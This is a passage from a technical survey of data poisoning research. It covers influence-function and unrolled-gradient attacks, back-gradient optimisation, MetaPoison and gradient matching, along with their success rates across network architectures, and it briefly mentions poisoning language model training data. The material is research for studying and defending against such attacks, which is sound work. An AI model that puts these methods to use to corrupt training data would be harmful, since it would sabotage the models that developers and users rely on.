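Each product takes about as much computation as two gradients. An exact solution can take p rounds, but Koh and Liang note that fewer usually give a good approximation. They also use a method that needs less computation, which builds up the answer as a series and estimates H from one randomly chosen training example at a time.

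Conjugate gradients solve the storage problem but require all curvature to be positive. Researchers usually meet this condition by adding damping, which replaces H with H + δI for a small positive δ. A direction with curvature κ then responds in proportion to 1/(κ + δ) instead of 1/κ. With δ = 0.01, this factor hardly changes for a direction of curvature 1, but it falls from 10,000 to about 99 for a direction of curvature 0.0001.

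If H has strongly negative curvature, a small δ is not enough. Many researchers therefore use the Gauss-Newton matrix, which leaves out the part of H that can make the curvature negative. For the two-weight network, its entries are v², uv, uv and u², so it equals H at a minimum but differs elsewhere. The damped version is always invertible, and *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) reports that it tends to work well in practice.

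Damping has the same effect as penalising the learner for moving away from its current weights, so the attacker computes the response of a learner that stays close to them. Vicol and colleagues show that cutting the series short to save time has a similar effect. Stopping after K terms with step size α is roughly equivalent to damping of 1/(αK).

### Attacking only the last layer

An attacker can avoid all four problems if the victim trains only the last layer of the network. Koh and Liang attacked a model of this kind, built on the pretrained image network Inception v3. The victim trained the last layer to tell dogs from fish, using 900 images of each. Before the attack, the model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly.

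The attacker chose one of these 591 test images and tried to make the model misclassify it by altering training images without changing their labels. At each of 100 steps, the attacker moved every pixel of those training images slightly in the direction given by the sign of the attack gradient, then retrained the last layer. The changes were kept so small that each altered image was identical to the original when stored at the usual 8 bits per colour value. Altering one training image was enough to cause misclassification for 57% of the test images, and altering two was enough for 77%. Altering ten, about 0.6% of the training set, worked for all but one.

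In these attacks, Koh and Liang altered the training set separately for each test image. In another experiment, they targeted 30 photographs of the same dog together, and altering one training image changed the prediction for 16 of them.

This is still an attack on a convex learner. The fixed layers turn each image into a list of features, and training the last layer on those features is logistic regression. The Hessian covers only the last layer's weights. The attack gradient also includes the derivative of the features with respect to the pixels, which is easy to compute because the poison doesn't change the fixed layers. Koh and Liang describe the attack as mathematically equivalent to the earlier ones on SVMs and other convex learners.

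The deep features nevertheless made the attack much harder to see. An altered image moved less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and its class centre when measured in pixels, but about the full average distance when measured in features. The earlier SVM attack had to change its digits visibly. The threat is realistic because keeping most layers fixed is common in computer vision, but if a victim retrains every layer, the new features could respond differently. Koh and Liang also expected the attack to become harder with more training data.

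### Testing the formula on whole networks

With damping and Hessian-vector products, an attacker can apply the formula to all layers of a network. The main evidence on whether the result is right comes from research on influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. The influence of an example z on the trained weights is −H⁻¹∇_w L(z, w*). The attack gradient uses the same inverse Hessian but measures the effect of moving an example instead of reweighting it. Researchers can easily check influence estimates by removing an example, retraining, and comparing the actual change with the estimate.

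Koh and Liang did this for their small convolutional network, using damping of 0.01. When they removed each of the 100 most influential training images in turn and retrained from the existing weights, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86. They also looked at kinks, which many networks have because their units output max(0, z). On a linear SVM, whose hinge loss has a similar kink, the estimates were poor until they replaced the hinge with a smooth curve in the influence calculation. The correlation was then 0.95, so kinks seem to be less of a problem than the other obstacles.

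Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found much worse results on other networks. They began with a network small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, trained on Iris, a small flower data set. With weight decay (an L2 penalty on the network's weights), the rank correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining was 0.97. Without it, the Hessian was singular, and the correlation fell to 0.51 even with damping. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units per layer reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deeper networks also did worse. The exact Hessian was only marginally better than the faster approximation, so approximating the Hessian was not the main source of error.

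They then tested standard image networks. The table covers networks trained with weight decay and shows rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss. LeNet is an early convolutional network, and the numbers after VGG and ResNet give their depth in layers.

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
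| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The correlations fall steadily with depth, but each comes from a single test image, and the networks differ in design as well as depth. The networks all used the same weight decay too, which may suit some better than others. VGG13's correlation on CIFAR-10 was higher without it, at 0.73.

On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15, but the comparison itself was unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more passes over the full data, the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.68. Changes of that size could easily hide the effect of removing a single image.

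### What the estimates describe

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that the estimates are fairly accurate answers to a different question. They identified five reasons why an estimate can differ from the result of retraining from scratch:

- Retraining starts from the original random weights, while the estimate describes a change around the trained weights.
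- Damping keeps the estimate close to those weights.
- The network has not converged, so retraining also includes the effect of further training.
- The formula extrapolates in a straight line.
- The solver finds only an approximate solution.

In every network they tested, the first three accounted for most of the difference. For a small language model, early stopping mattered most.

They then defined a training problem for which the damped formula is correct:

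minimise (1/N) Σ D_i(w, w_s) − ε L(z, w) + (δ/2)‖w − w_s‖² over w

Here w_s are the weights at which training stopped, and ε is how much example z is downweighted, with ε = 1/N for complete removal. D_i, a Bregman divergence, measures how far the prediction for training example i has moved from the prediction at w_s. The learner must therefore increase its loss on z while changing its other predictions and its weights as little as possible.

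When ε is zero, w_s is the exact minimum of this problem, even if the original training stopped early. The damping term makes the curvature there positive in every direction, so the implicit function theorem applies, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) shows step by step. The Hessian at w_s is exactly the damped Gauss-Newton matrix, so the apparent approximation is the exact derivative for a learner that stays near w_s.

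Bae and colleagues compared the estimates with three kinds of retraining for five networks on MNIST. The correlation ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 for retraining from scratch, from −0.28 to 0.51 for retraining from the trained weights, and from 0.81 to 0.99 for their modified problem. They removed only 20 randomly chosen examples per network, so the low correlations are noisy. Basu and colleagues had removed the most influential examples and found worse agreement for less influential ones. Their choice of examples is closer to an attacker's, since an attacker wants examples with a large effect.

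The two teams also reached different conclusions about network size. Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship between depth and any of the five errors, and the error from straight-line extrapolation shrank in wider networks. This fits the theory that very wide networks behave almost linearly, with an exact formula available in the limit of infinite width. But Bae and colleagues measured the separate errors on one type of network, while Basu and colleagues measured overall agreement with retraining, so both could be right. If the estimates do get worse with size, attacks that use them will make large networks look less vulnerable than they are.

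The formula should work best for an attacker if the victim starts from a model the attacker also has and trains it only briefly, because the weights then stay close to their starting values. It is much less reliable if the victim starts from random weights.

Vicol and colleagues show how large the difference between these two cases can be in dataset distillation, a bilevel problem in which the designer looks for a few synthetic images that train a good classifier. In the cold-start method, the classifier trains from scratch each time the images change. In the warm-start method, it continues from its previous weights, which takes much less computation. With ten synthetic MNIST images, the warm-start classifier reached 97.5% accuracy on the real data and the cold-start classifier reached 89.1%. But a new classifier trained from scratch on the final warm-start images reached only 17.1%. The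 warm-start classifier had learned from the whole sequence of images, and the final ten contained little of that information.

An attacker who saves time by never retraining from scratch runs the same risk. The poison may work on the attacker's model, which was trained on every earlier version of it, but have little effect on a victim's model trained only on the final version. This problem does not arise with a strongly convex loss if each round of training converges, because continued training and retraining from scratch then reach the same minimum.

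### Recent improvements

Some recent work improves the Hessian approximation or avoids the Hessian altogether. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, 2025) found that more accurate Hessian approximations consistently gave better influence estimates in a controlled classification task. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) replaces the inverse Hessian with statistics from randomly sampled models near the trained one. This method works for models with billions of parameters and matches the best Hessian-based methods. Attackers have also used these tools, for instance to choose which examples in a language model's training data to poison.

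Poisoning attacks that rely on influence estimates still seem to work poorly on language models. Infusion (2026) uses these estimates to select and alter existing training examples. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), it changes behaviour reliably only in image models, and its effect on transformers and language models fades as training continues.

The formula also has a better theoretical justification. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) compared it with differentiating through every training step, which does not require a minimum. They proved that the two methods give the same response after long training, apart from movement along the flat directions of the loss. The proof does not assume convexity, but it does assume that training settles at a local minimum with steadily shrinking steps. If training settles at a saddle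 point instead, they expect the response to grow without limit.

In a small regression task, predicting the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two methods reached about 90% late in training. The flat directions had almost no effect on the measured predictions. At least in this task, the missing inverse was a minor problem, and the length of training mattered more.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, dropped the formula and differentiated through the whole training run. They fixed the starting weights and the order of the data, which makes the trained model a function of its training set. They then removed random 1% subsets of the training data and compared the predicted losses with the actual ones. The correlation was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, against 0.25 for earlier methods. It was 0.97 for instruction fine-tuning of Gemma-2B, a language model with about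 two billion parameters, where earlier methods did no better than guessing. A deep network's response to its training data can therefore be highly predictable if the training run is known and smooth enough to differentiate.

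## The first attacks through a neural network's whole training run

Gradient descent is a sequence of simple calculations, so an attacker can differentiate through it. Unrolling does this by treating T training steps as one function that takes the poison point as input and returns the trained weights. It doesn't require training to reach a minimum or the attacker to invert a Hessian, so it also works when training stops early.

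### Differentiating through the training steps

With step size η, each step of gradient descent computes

w_{t+1} = w_t − η ∇_w L_train(w_t, x_c)

The poison point affects the new weights directly, through the gradient at this step, and indirectly, because it has already changed w_t. The chain rule gives one term for each effect:

dw_{t+1}/dx_c = (I − ηH_t) dw_t/dx_c − η ∂²L_train/∂w∂x_c

Here I is the identity matrix, H_t is the Hessian at w_t, and the mixed derivative is also taken at w_t. The starting weights do not depend on the poison, so dw_0/dx_c is zero. If training converges, the derivative stops changing from step to step. Setting dw_{t+1}/dx_c equal to dw_t/dx_c and solving gives −H⁻¹ ∂²L_train/∂w∂x_c, the exact formula for convex learners.

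In the ridge regression example with the poison at x_c = 1, the training gradient is 7w − 4 and the mixed derivative is 2w + 1. A learner that starts at w = 0 with a step size of 0.1 goes through these values:

| Training steps | w | dw/dx_c | Attack gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 0.52 | −0.21 | 0.101 |
| 3 | 0.556 | −0.267 | 0.119 |
| Full convergence | 0.571 | −0.306 | 0.131 |

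Three steps give 90% of the attack gradient for the fully trained model. If the victim also stops after three steps, 0.119 is the exact value.

For a large model, it takes much less computation to apply the chain rule backwards, from the end of training to the start. Instead of all of dw_t/dx_c, this requires only one vector, a, with one entry per parameter. It begins as ∇_w L(D_val, w_T), the gradient of the validation loss at the final weights. For each training step, from the last to the first, the attacker then

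- adds −η (∂²L_train/∂w∂x_c)ᵀ a to the attack gradient, and
- replaces a with (I − ηH_t) a.

Both operations need only products of second derivatives with a vector, so the backward pass, like training, takes time proportional to T. In the ridge example, the third training step contributes 0.091 to the attack gradient, the second 0.024 and the first 0.004. Each later step multiplies the earlier contributions by 0.3, so they soon become very small, which is why an attacker can often train for only a few steps.

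### How many steps are enough

Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, prove a bound on the error for training steps that are contractions, which means that each step brings any two weight vectors closer together by at least a fixed factor ρ < 1. After k steps, the error in dw/dx_c is at most

ρᵏ E₀ + k ρᵏ⁻¹ Γ e₀

where E₀ is the initial error in the derivative, e₀ is the initial distance of the weights from the solution, and Γ measures how strongly the derivatives of a training step depend on the weights. In the ridge example ρ is 0.3 and Γ is 0.2, and the bound gives 0.039 after three steps, which is exactly the error in the table.

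Because of the factor k in the second term, the error can grow before it shrinks, even while the weights steadily approach the solution. Scieur, Gidel and colleagues (2022) named this effect in *The Curse of Unrolling*. It appears in the ridge example if the step size is 0.25 instead of 0.1. The weights still converge, but after three steps dw/dx_c is +0.047, which has the wrong sign, so an attacker who followed it would move the poison in the wrong direction. After four steps it is −0.69, more than twice the correct value, and the error begins to fall only after that.

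Scieur and colleagues show that, for quadratic losses, choosing the step size involves a trade-off. Large steps eventually give fast convergence, but only after an initial phase whose length grows with the ratio of the steepest to the flattest curvature. Smaller steps shorten or remove that phase but slow later convergence. Another remedy, from Mehmood and colleagues, is to run training in full but stop the backward pass before it reaches the earliest steps, which also saves memory.

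Neither analysis covers deep networks. Gradient descent with small enough steps is a contraction on a strongly convex loss, but not on a loss with several minima, where two learners can settle in different minima instead of continuing to get closer. In *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015) differentiated through 50 training steps of a network with two hidden layers. At high learning rates, the final loss became so jagged that its gradient poorly predicted the effect of any but the smallest changes. They therefore started with low learning rates and stopped once the gradients began to grow.

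### Running training backwards to save memory

The backward pass needs the weights from every training step, in reverse order. If each step's weights take up a gigabyte and training runs for tens of thousands of steps, storing them all requires tens of terabytes.

Domke (2012), in *Generic Methods for Optimization-Based Modeling*, had worked out backward passes for gradient descent and two faster methods, to train models that clean up or label images. On a small image-cleaning task, 15 steps of either faster method gave about the same test error as optimising to high accuracy, with much less computation. Domke fixed the number of steps in advance because a learner that stops at a chosen accuracy may take one step more or fewer when its input changes slightly, which makes the result non-differentiable. With so few steps, storing all the intermediate results was not a problem.

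Maclaurin and colleagues wanted to differentiate through much longer runs, so they recomputed the weights by reversing the training. Their learner used gradient descent with momentum, which keeps a velocity v as well as the weights:

v_{t+1} = γ v_t − (1 − γ) ∇_w L_train(w_t)

w_{t+1} = w_t + α v_{t+1}

Here α is the learning rate, and γ, often around 0.9, sets how much of the old velocity remains. At the end of training both w and v are known. Subtracting αv_{t+1} from w_{t+1} gives w_t, and the gradient at w_t then gives v_t = [v_{t+1} + (1 − γ) ∇_w L_train(w_t)]/γ.

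On a real computer this "fails utterly", in their words, because dividing by 0.9 a hundred times multiplies a rounding error by almost 38,000. They solved this by storing the digits that each multiplication by γ discards. At γ = 0.9 this takes about 0.15 bits per parameter per step, compared with 32 bits to store the parameter itself, so the method needs about 200 times less memory.

They used the gradients mainly to tune training settings, but also treated the training data as a setting to tune. Starting from ten blank images, one for each digit, they adjusted the pixels to make a model trained on them perform as well as possible on 10,000 real digits. A poisoning attacker can use the same gradient to change training data so that the model performs worse.

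Muñoz-González and colleagues did this in 2017, using plain gradient descent with a fixed step size and no momentum. Each time their attacker updates the poison point, it trains the model for T steps, runs the training backwards to get the attack gradient, and moves the point along it. They call the method back-gradient optimisation.

### Can plain gradient descent be retraced?

Muñoz-González and colleagues say that gradient descent with a fixed step size η can be traced backwards exactly, but their algorithm only does so approximately. To recover the weights w_t from w_{t+1}, it adds η times the gradient at w_{t+1}, although the original step used the gradient at w_t.

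In the ridge example, the first training step goes from 0 to 0.4. The gradient at 0.4 is −1.2, so stepping back gives 0.4 − 0.12 = 0.28 instead of 0. Three steps back from 0.556 give 0.496 instead of 0. With momentum (γ = 0.9, α = 1), the first step also goes from 0 to 0.4, but the velocity is then 0.4, and subtracting it from the new position gives exactly 0. Plain gradient descent is the case γ = 0, where the formula for v_t divides by zero.

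Engstrom and colleagues also state that stochastic gradient descent, which computes each gradient on a small batch of examples, is not reversible without momentum. They add that reversal causes precision problems in practice. Their method instead saves some intermediate states and repeats parts of training to recover the others.

If the step size is small enough, the attacker can in principle recover the earlier weights, because only one w_t could have led to w_{t+1}. The attacker can find w_t by repeating the backward step, each time using the gradient at the latest estimate. In the example, this gives 0.28, 0.196, 0.137 and eventually 0. But it multiplies the number of gradients to compute, and any error in w_{t+1} grows by a factor of 1/0.3 with every step back. At a step size of 1/7, recovery is impossible because the learner reaches the minimum in one step from any starting point.

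The mistake may have done little harm in the 2017 experiments. Its effect shrinks quickly with the step size. At a step size of 0.1, the first step back misses by 70% of the step's length, but at 0.01 it misses by 7%. The attack gradient can also be useful even when the retraced weights are wrong. For three training steps in the ridge example, the published algorithm gives a gradient of 0.130. The correct value for that short run is 0.119, but 0.130 is closer to the fully trained model's value of 0.131. This is because the retraced weights stay near the minimum, where the exact formula takes its derivatives. That explanation does not apply to a deep network that is still far from a minimum.

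The memory saving was also unnecessary for most of these experiments. The small neural network had fewer than 5,000 parameters and trained for 200 steps, so all its intermediate weights would have fit in about three megabytes.

### Spam, ransomware and handwritten digits

The first experiments compared three learners: logistic regression, Adaline (a linear classifier that minimises squared error) and a neural network with one hidden layer of ten units. One task was to detect spam in the Spambase collection, using 54 features that record whether particular words occur in an email. The other was to distinguish 530 samples of ransomware (software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment) from 549 harmless programs, using 400 features of their behaviour.

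Each training set had 100 examples, and the attacker measured the damage on another 400. The attacker knew the training data and the learning algorithm, and inserted up to 20 poison points. To get stable gradients, Muñoz-González and colleagues unrolled 200 training steps for the neural network, 100 for logistic regression and 80 for Adaline. They averaged the results over ten random splits of the data.

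On Spambase, with 15% of the training data poisoned, error rose to as much as 30% for both linear classifiers and 25% for the neural network. But on the ransomware data, the neural network was about as vulnerable as the linear classifiers. The network had a single layer of ten units, so these results provide little evidence about deep networks.

They then tested whether poison made for one learner harms another. Poison made for either linear classifier damaged the other about as much as its intended target. It did less damage to the neural network, though the effect was still noticeable. Poison made for the neural network had much less effect on the linear classifiers. In these tests, an attacker who had to guess the victim's model would have done better with a linear surrogate.

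Another experiment tested the attack on logistic regression with all ten MNIST digits, using 1,000 training images and 60 unrolled steps. Just under 6% poison almost doubled the error, while random label flips did far less harm. The damage was similar for most digits, though 5 was among the easier ones to poison. In a second version, the attacker wanted the model to classify 8s as 3s and did not care about the other digits. The attack therefore minimised the loss on validation images of 8s labelled as 3s. With less than 4% poison, the error on 8s rose from about 20% to 50%, mostly because the model misclassified them as 3s. The error on 3s also rose slightly.

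### The convolutional network

The study's only deep network was a convolutional network trained on 1,000 images to distinguish the digits 1, 5 and 6. The attacker added ten poison images and optimised them one at a time, in two passes over the ten. At each step, a line search chose how far to move along the gradient, which reduced the number of times the network had to be trained.

The network's error rose slightly, but not significantly, and random label flips had no substantial effect on it either. Under the same conditions, poisoning raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%, while random label flips raised it only to 2.1%. Poison made for logistic regression had no effect on the network, and poison made for the network affected logistic regression no more than random label flips did.

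Ten images in 1,000 are enough to harm some learners, so the result shows a difference between the two models under this attack. It is weak evidence that deep networks are more robust in general, because it comes from one network, three digits, five random splits of the data and a poison rate just under 1%. Muñoz-González and colleagues called the lack of a more extensive evaluation of deep networks the main limitation of their work.

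The result could also be due to a weak attack, since the algorithm computed its gradient from a shortened training run that it retraced only approximately. The poison images are ambiguous evidence. Those made for logistic regression had visibly changed, but those made for the network looked the same as the images they started from. Muñoz-González and colleagues suggest that the shape of the network's decision boundary might explain this, as it does for test images that fool a network after tiny changes. Koh and Liang's successful poison images were also indistinguishable from the originals. But the images made for this network did not work, and a poor attack gradient would also have left them unchanged, because the line search would have found no step that improved the attack.

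*Poisoning Attacks with Back gradient Optimization*, the code published by the researchers at Imperial College London and the University of Cagliari, contains an example for Adaline, logistic regression and a small neural network on the digits 1 and 7, but not the attack on the convolutional network.

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, later ran the back-gradient attack on the full MNIST data with 3% poison:

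| Victim | Clean accuracy | Loss of accuracy | Computing time for the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 2.53 points | 27 hours |
| Neural network with three layers | 98.04% | 0.37 points | 239 hours |
| Convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.09 points | 2,153 hours |

The ranking is the same as in 2017, although this experiment used all ten digits and more poison. The poisoned convolutional network misclassified nine more of the 10,000 test images, which could easily be chance. The models also started from very different error rates. The attack increased logistic regression's errors by a third, the three-layer network's by a fifth and the convolutional network's by a tenth, so the gap between the models is much smaller in relative terms than in raw accuracy lost.

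The back-gradient attack creates its poison points one at a time, so attacking the convolutional network took about 90 days of computing. Lu and colleagues also found that the attack weakened as the training set grew, with the poison rate fixed at 3%. The very small training sets used in 2017 may therefore have made all the learners look easier to poison than they would be in practice.

### An earlier attack on neural networks

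In August 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues claimed to be the first to poison a deep network through all its layers without a surrogate. *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, March 2017) had already described a gradient-based attack on neural networks, including a convolutional one.

Yang and colleagues attack a network that has finished training on clean data and continues to learn from new inputs. The attacker knows the network's weights and sends it one poison image with a wrong label. The network takes one gradient step on that image, and the attacker measures the updated network's loss on a group of normal images. In the notation above, this is unrolling with T = 1 from the trained weights. Yang and colleagues considered the second derivatives too difficult to calculate, so they estimated the gradient by changing each input value slightly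 and measuring the loss again, 3,072 times for a CIFAR-10 image.

A single poison image reduced the accuracy of a small MNIST network from 96.8% to 8.8%, slightly below chance, and that of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from 71.2% to 20.5%. Creating one poison image took almost six minutes for MNIST and almost an hour for CIFAR-10, with 1,000 normal images used to measure the loss. A second network, trained to generate poison faster, took about 4 seconds for MNIST and 14 for CIFAR-10, and its poison reduced accuracy to 16.6% and 20.7%.

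These figures differ sharply from those for the convolutional network of Muñoz-González and colleagues, which ten poison images hardly affected, mainly because the victims learn differently. In the 2017 back-gradient experiments, the network trained on the poison together with 1,000 clean images, which pulled the weights back towards correct answers. Yang and colleagues' network took a whole step on the poison alone, and that step was so large that even an ordinary image with a wrong label and no optimisation lowered accuracy on MNIST to about 70%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that regular retraining of a much larger network could weaken the attack.

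Yang and colleagues thus preceded Muñoz-González and colleagues with a gradient-based attack that changes every layer of a neural network. Muñoz-González and colleagues, who do not cite them, were the first of the two groups to differentiate through many training steps on a mixture of clean and poisoned data.

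## Experiments on single images: short unrolling and gradient matching across architectures

Making a network misclassify one image is easier than lowering its overall accuracy, and in 2020 two methods made such targeted attacks computationally practical against deep networks. Both use clean-label poison, in which the attacker leaves the labels of the poison images correct and changes their pixels so slightly that the images still look normal. Each colour value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, can change by at most ε.

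Earlier targeted attacks on deep networks mostly avoided the bilevel problem. In feature collision, the attacker alters a training image until it and the target image have almost the same representation in the last hidden layer of a trained network. If the victim keeps the layers up to that one nearly unchanged, the two representations stay close and the network gives both images the same label. But a victim who trains from scratch learns new features, and Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) found in *MetaPoison* that feature collision never worked in that case.

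### Two training steps on 24 networks

MetaPoison uses unrolling, but only through two training steps. The attacker knows neither the victim's starting weights nor the order of its data, and Huang and colleagues found that poison made on a single network works only for that network's weights at that moment. They therefore use 24 surrogate networks, each at a different stage of training. To update the poison, the attacker

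1. copies each surrogate and trains the copy for two steps on data that include the poison,
2. measures each copy's adversarial loss, which is low if the copy gives the target image the label the attacker wants,
3. averages the 24 losses, differentiates the average with respect to the poison's pixels and moves the pixels accordingly, within the limit, and
4. trains the original surrogates for one more epoch (a pass through the training data) without the poison, and restarts any that have reached the last stage from new random weights.

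Two training steps are never enough to flip the target. In one example, the average adversarial loss after two steps fell from about 9 to about 4 as the poison improved, but the attack succeeds only when the loss is below zero. The victim, however, takes thousands of steps on the poisoned data, and the small effects accumulate. Unrolling a single step gave worse poison, while anything from two to nine steps worked about equally well. The number of surrogates mattered more. Poison made with only one was ineffective, and success levelled off at around 24 surrogates.

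The method makes 60 updates, each using two unrolled steps on 24 networks. Differentiating back through the steps doubles the computation, so each poison image requires 2 × 2 × 60 × 24 = 5,760 forward and backward passes. Making 500 poison images took about six hours on one graphics processor (GPU). The back-gradient attack on a convolutional network took about 90 days, although it had a harder goal and made more poison points.

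These 500 images are 1% of CIFAR-10's training set. At that rate, between 40% and 90% of attacks on networks trained from scratch succeeded, depending on the network and the two classes. If the victim only fine-tuned a network that the attacker also had, 25 images were enough for a 100% success rate. With 0.5% of the training set poisoned, more than 15% of attacks succeeded on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hides its network design.

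### Matching the target's gradient

An attacker with no restrictions could simply add the target image to the training set with the wrong label. Each training step on that image would move the weights against the gradient ∇_w L(x_t, y_adv), where x_t is the target and y_adv the label the attacker wants. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, produce nearly the same push with correctly labelled images. Their attacker minimises

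1 − cos( ∇_w L(x_t, y_adv), Σ ∇_w L(x_i + Δ_i, y_i) )

over the changes Δ_i to the poison images x_i. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The weights w come from a network trained on clean data and stay fixed throughout.

Gradient matching needs no unrolling because the attacker can estimate the effect of one short training step without taking it. A step of size η changes the adversarial loss by approximately −η times the inner product of the adversarial gradient and the training gradient. The clean images also contribute to this product, but the attacker can ignore their contribution because it does not depend on the poison. Cosine similarity divides the product by the lengths of the gradients, so the objective is insensitive to these lengths, which vary greatly during training.

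Geiping and colleagues prove that if the gradients of the training loss and the adversarial loss stay aligned throughout training, and the victim's steps are small enough, every step that lowers the training loss also lowers the adversarial loss. But their attacker aligns the gradients at only one set of weights, so whether they stay aligned has to be tested. In a ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned data, the average alignment stayed positive in every epoch, while in a network trained on clean data it became negative.

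Depth helps the attacker match gradients. In logistic regression on raw pixels, the gradient for a labeled image is the image multiplied by a number, so the gradients can match only if a weighted average of the poison images resembles the target. Small pixel changes cannot achieve this. In a deep network, the gradient depends on the image through many layers, and small pixel changes can change its direction much more.

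Data augmentation, the common practice of randomly cropping and flipping training images, can still disrupt the attack. When victims used it, the success rate fell from 100% to 32.5%. The rate recovered to 91% when the attacker applied the same random changes while making the poison.

Gradient matching was also the first method to work on networks trained from scratch on all of ImageNet. It took less than four GPU-hours, whereas Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison would have needed over 500 GPU-days. With 0.05% poison and ε = 8, the attack succeeded against a ResNet-18 for eight of ten targets, with one victim network trained per target.

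That poison rate is a twentieth of the 1% used on CIFAR-10, but the number of poison images is similar, about 600 versus 500. All the poison comes from the class whose label the attacker wants, so the attacker had to alter about half of an ImageNet class but only a tenth of a CIFAR-10 class. Schwarzschild and colleagues doubt that attackers could do this with images collected from the web. When they searched for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, no single source supplied more than 14 of the first 100 images.

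### Do some architectures resist better?

Geiping and colleagues compared four attacks on a six-layer convolutional network and a ResNet-18, both trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training images poisoned. Bullseye polytope, which is related to feature collision, surrounds the target with poisoned images in feature space.

| Attack | Six-layer network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86% | 90% |
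| MetaPoison | 35% | 43% |
| Bullseye polytope | 79% | 4% |
| Feature collision | 53% | 1% |

ResNet-18 was almost immune to the last two attacks, but gradient matching poisoned it at least as easily as the smaller network, even though the attacker could change pixels twice as much for the smaller one (ε = 32 instead of 16). Testing only the last two attacks would therefore have understated ResNet-18's vulnerability. MetaPoison used ε = 16 on both networks, and its results on the two are too close to tell apart with only ten targets.

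The benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues adds two architectures: MobileNet-V2, a compact design for phones, and VGG11, an older design without the skip connections of a ResNet. A skip connection carries a layer's input past the layer and adds it to the output. The attacker makes 500 poison images with ε = 8 on a ResNet-18, and the benchmark tests them on all three architectures, with 100 trials each. Geiping and colleagues later repeated the test of gradient matching with other sets of surrogates.

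| Surrogates | Tested by | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | Schwarzschild and colleagues | 45% | 25% | 8% |
| One ResNet-18 | Geiping and colleagues | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18 | Geiping and colleagues | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two of each architecture | Geiping and colleagues | 49% | 38% | 35% |

Most of VGG11's apparent robustness in the first three rows came from the poison failing to transfer to it. When the surrogates included two VGG11 networks, the success rate against it rose from 7% to 35% without any more poison. The remaining gap between ResNet-18 and the other two networks, VGG11 and MobileNet-V2, is only about two standard errors. It also does not follow model size, since MobileNet-V2 has far fewer parameters than VGG11 but was about equally easy to poison.

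Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using their average and spread over the current batch, may explain why some poison fails to transfer. In the MetaPoison experiments, poison made on a ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on other architectures, while poison made on a VGG13 was much less effective on a ResNet20. Huang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation, which their VGG13 lacked, keeps the poison from fitting one surrogate too closely. This would make VGG13 a poor surrogate, but it would not make VGG13 harder to poison. VGG13 also has no skip connections, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two features.

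Skip connections might explain why attacks on features do so badly against ResNets. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that bullseye polytope succeeded in 44% of attacks on a VGG16 trained from scratch on TinyImageNet, a data set of 100,000 images in 200 classes. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded in 3% of attacks on a ResNet-18, which is only slightly deeper. Depth is therefore unlikely to be the reason, but the data sets also differ, and none of these studies added or removed skip connections while keeping everything else fixed.

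Geiping and colleagues varied size on its own by changing the width of a ResNet-18, which is the number of channels in its layers. The standard width is 64. Below 16, the attack worked better when it matched both the length and direction of the gradients, but this version did not improve as the networks widened. Above 16, matching only the direction worked better, and Geiping and colleagues think this version exploits the greater capacity of wide networks. This is some evidence that width helps the attacker, although matching only the direction at every width would exaggerate the difference.

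The victim's training setup can matter as much as its architecture. In the attack's original setting, feature collision succeeded in 92% of attempts on one small network. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the architecture but added data augmentation, normalised the inputs and changed the optimiser, the rate fell to 51%.

### Easy and hard targets

All of these success rates are averages over a few randomly chosen targets. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) retested gradient matching on a much larger sample of 100 CIFAR-10 plane images. It tried all nine wrong labels for each image and repeated every attack on eight networks. With 1% poison, the average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks worked every time and 17% worked less than 40% of the time.

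Xu and colleagues could predict much of this variation without running an attack. They trained 100 clean networks and recorded how often they classified each image correctly, across all networks and all 40 epochs. The attack's average success rate was 94% for images that the networks often got wrong, but as low as 47% with some of the wrong labels for images that they almost always got right.

This complicates comparisons between architectures. A more accurate network classifies more images reliably, and that alone may make random targets harder to attack. Xu and colleagues compared images rather than networks, so the size of this effect is unknown. A fair test would at least report attack success separately for easy and hard targets.

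They also propose measuring how hard a target is by the smallest single gradient step that makes a clean model give it the wrong label. A longer step should mean a harder target. This requires only the clean model's weights, with no need to make poison, but it measures how easily someone could edit the weights directly. An attacker who can alter only training images may be unable to produce that edit.

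### From pixels to words

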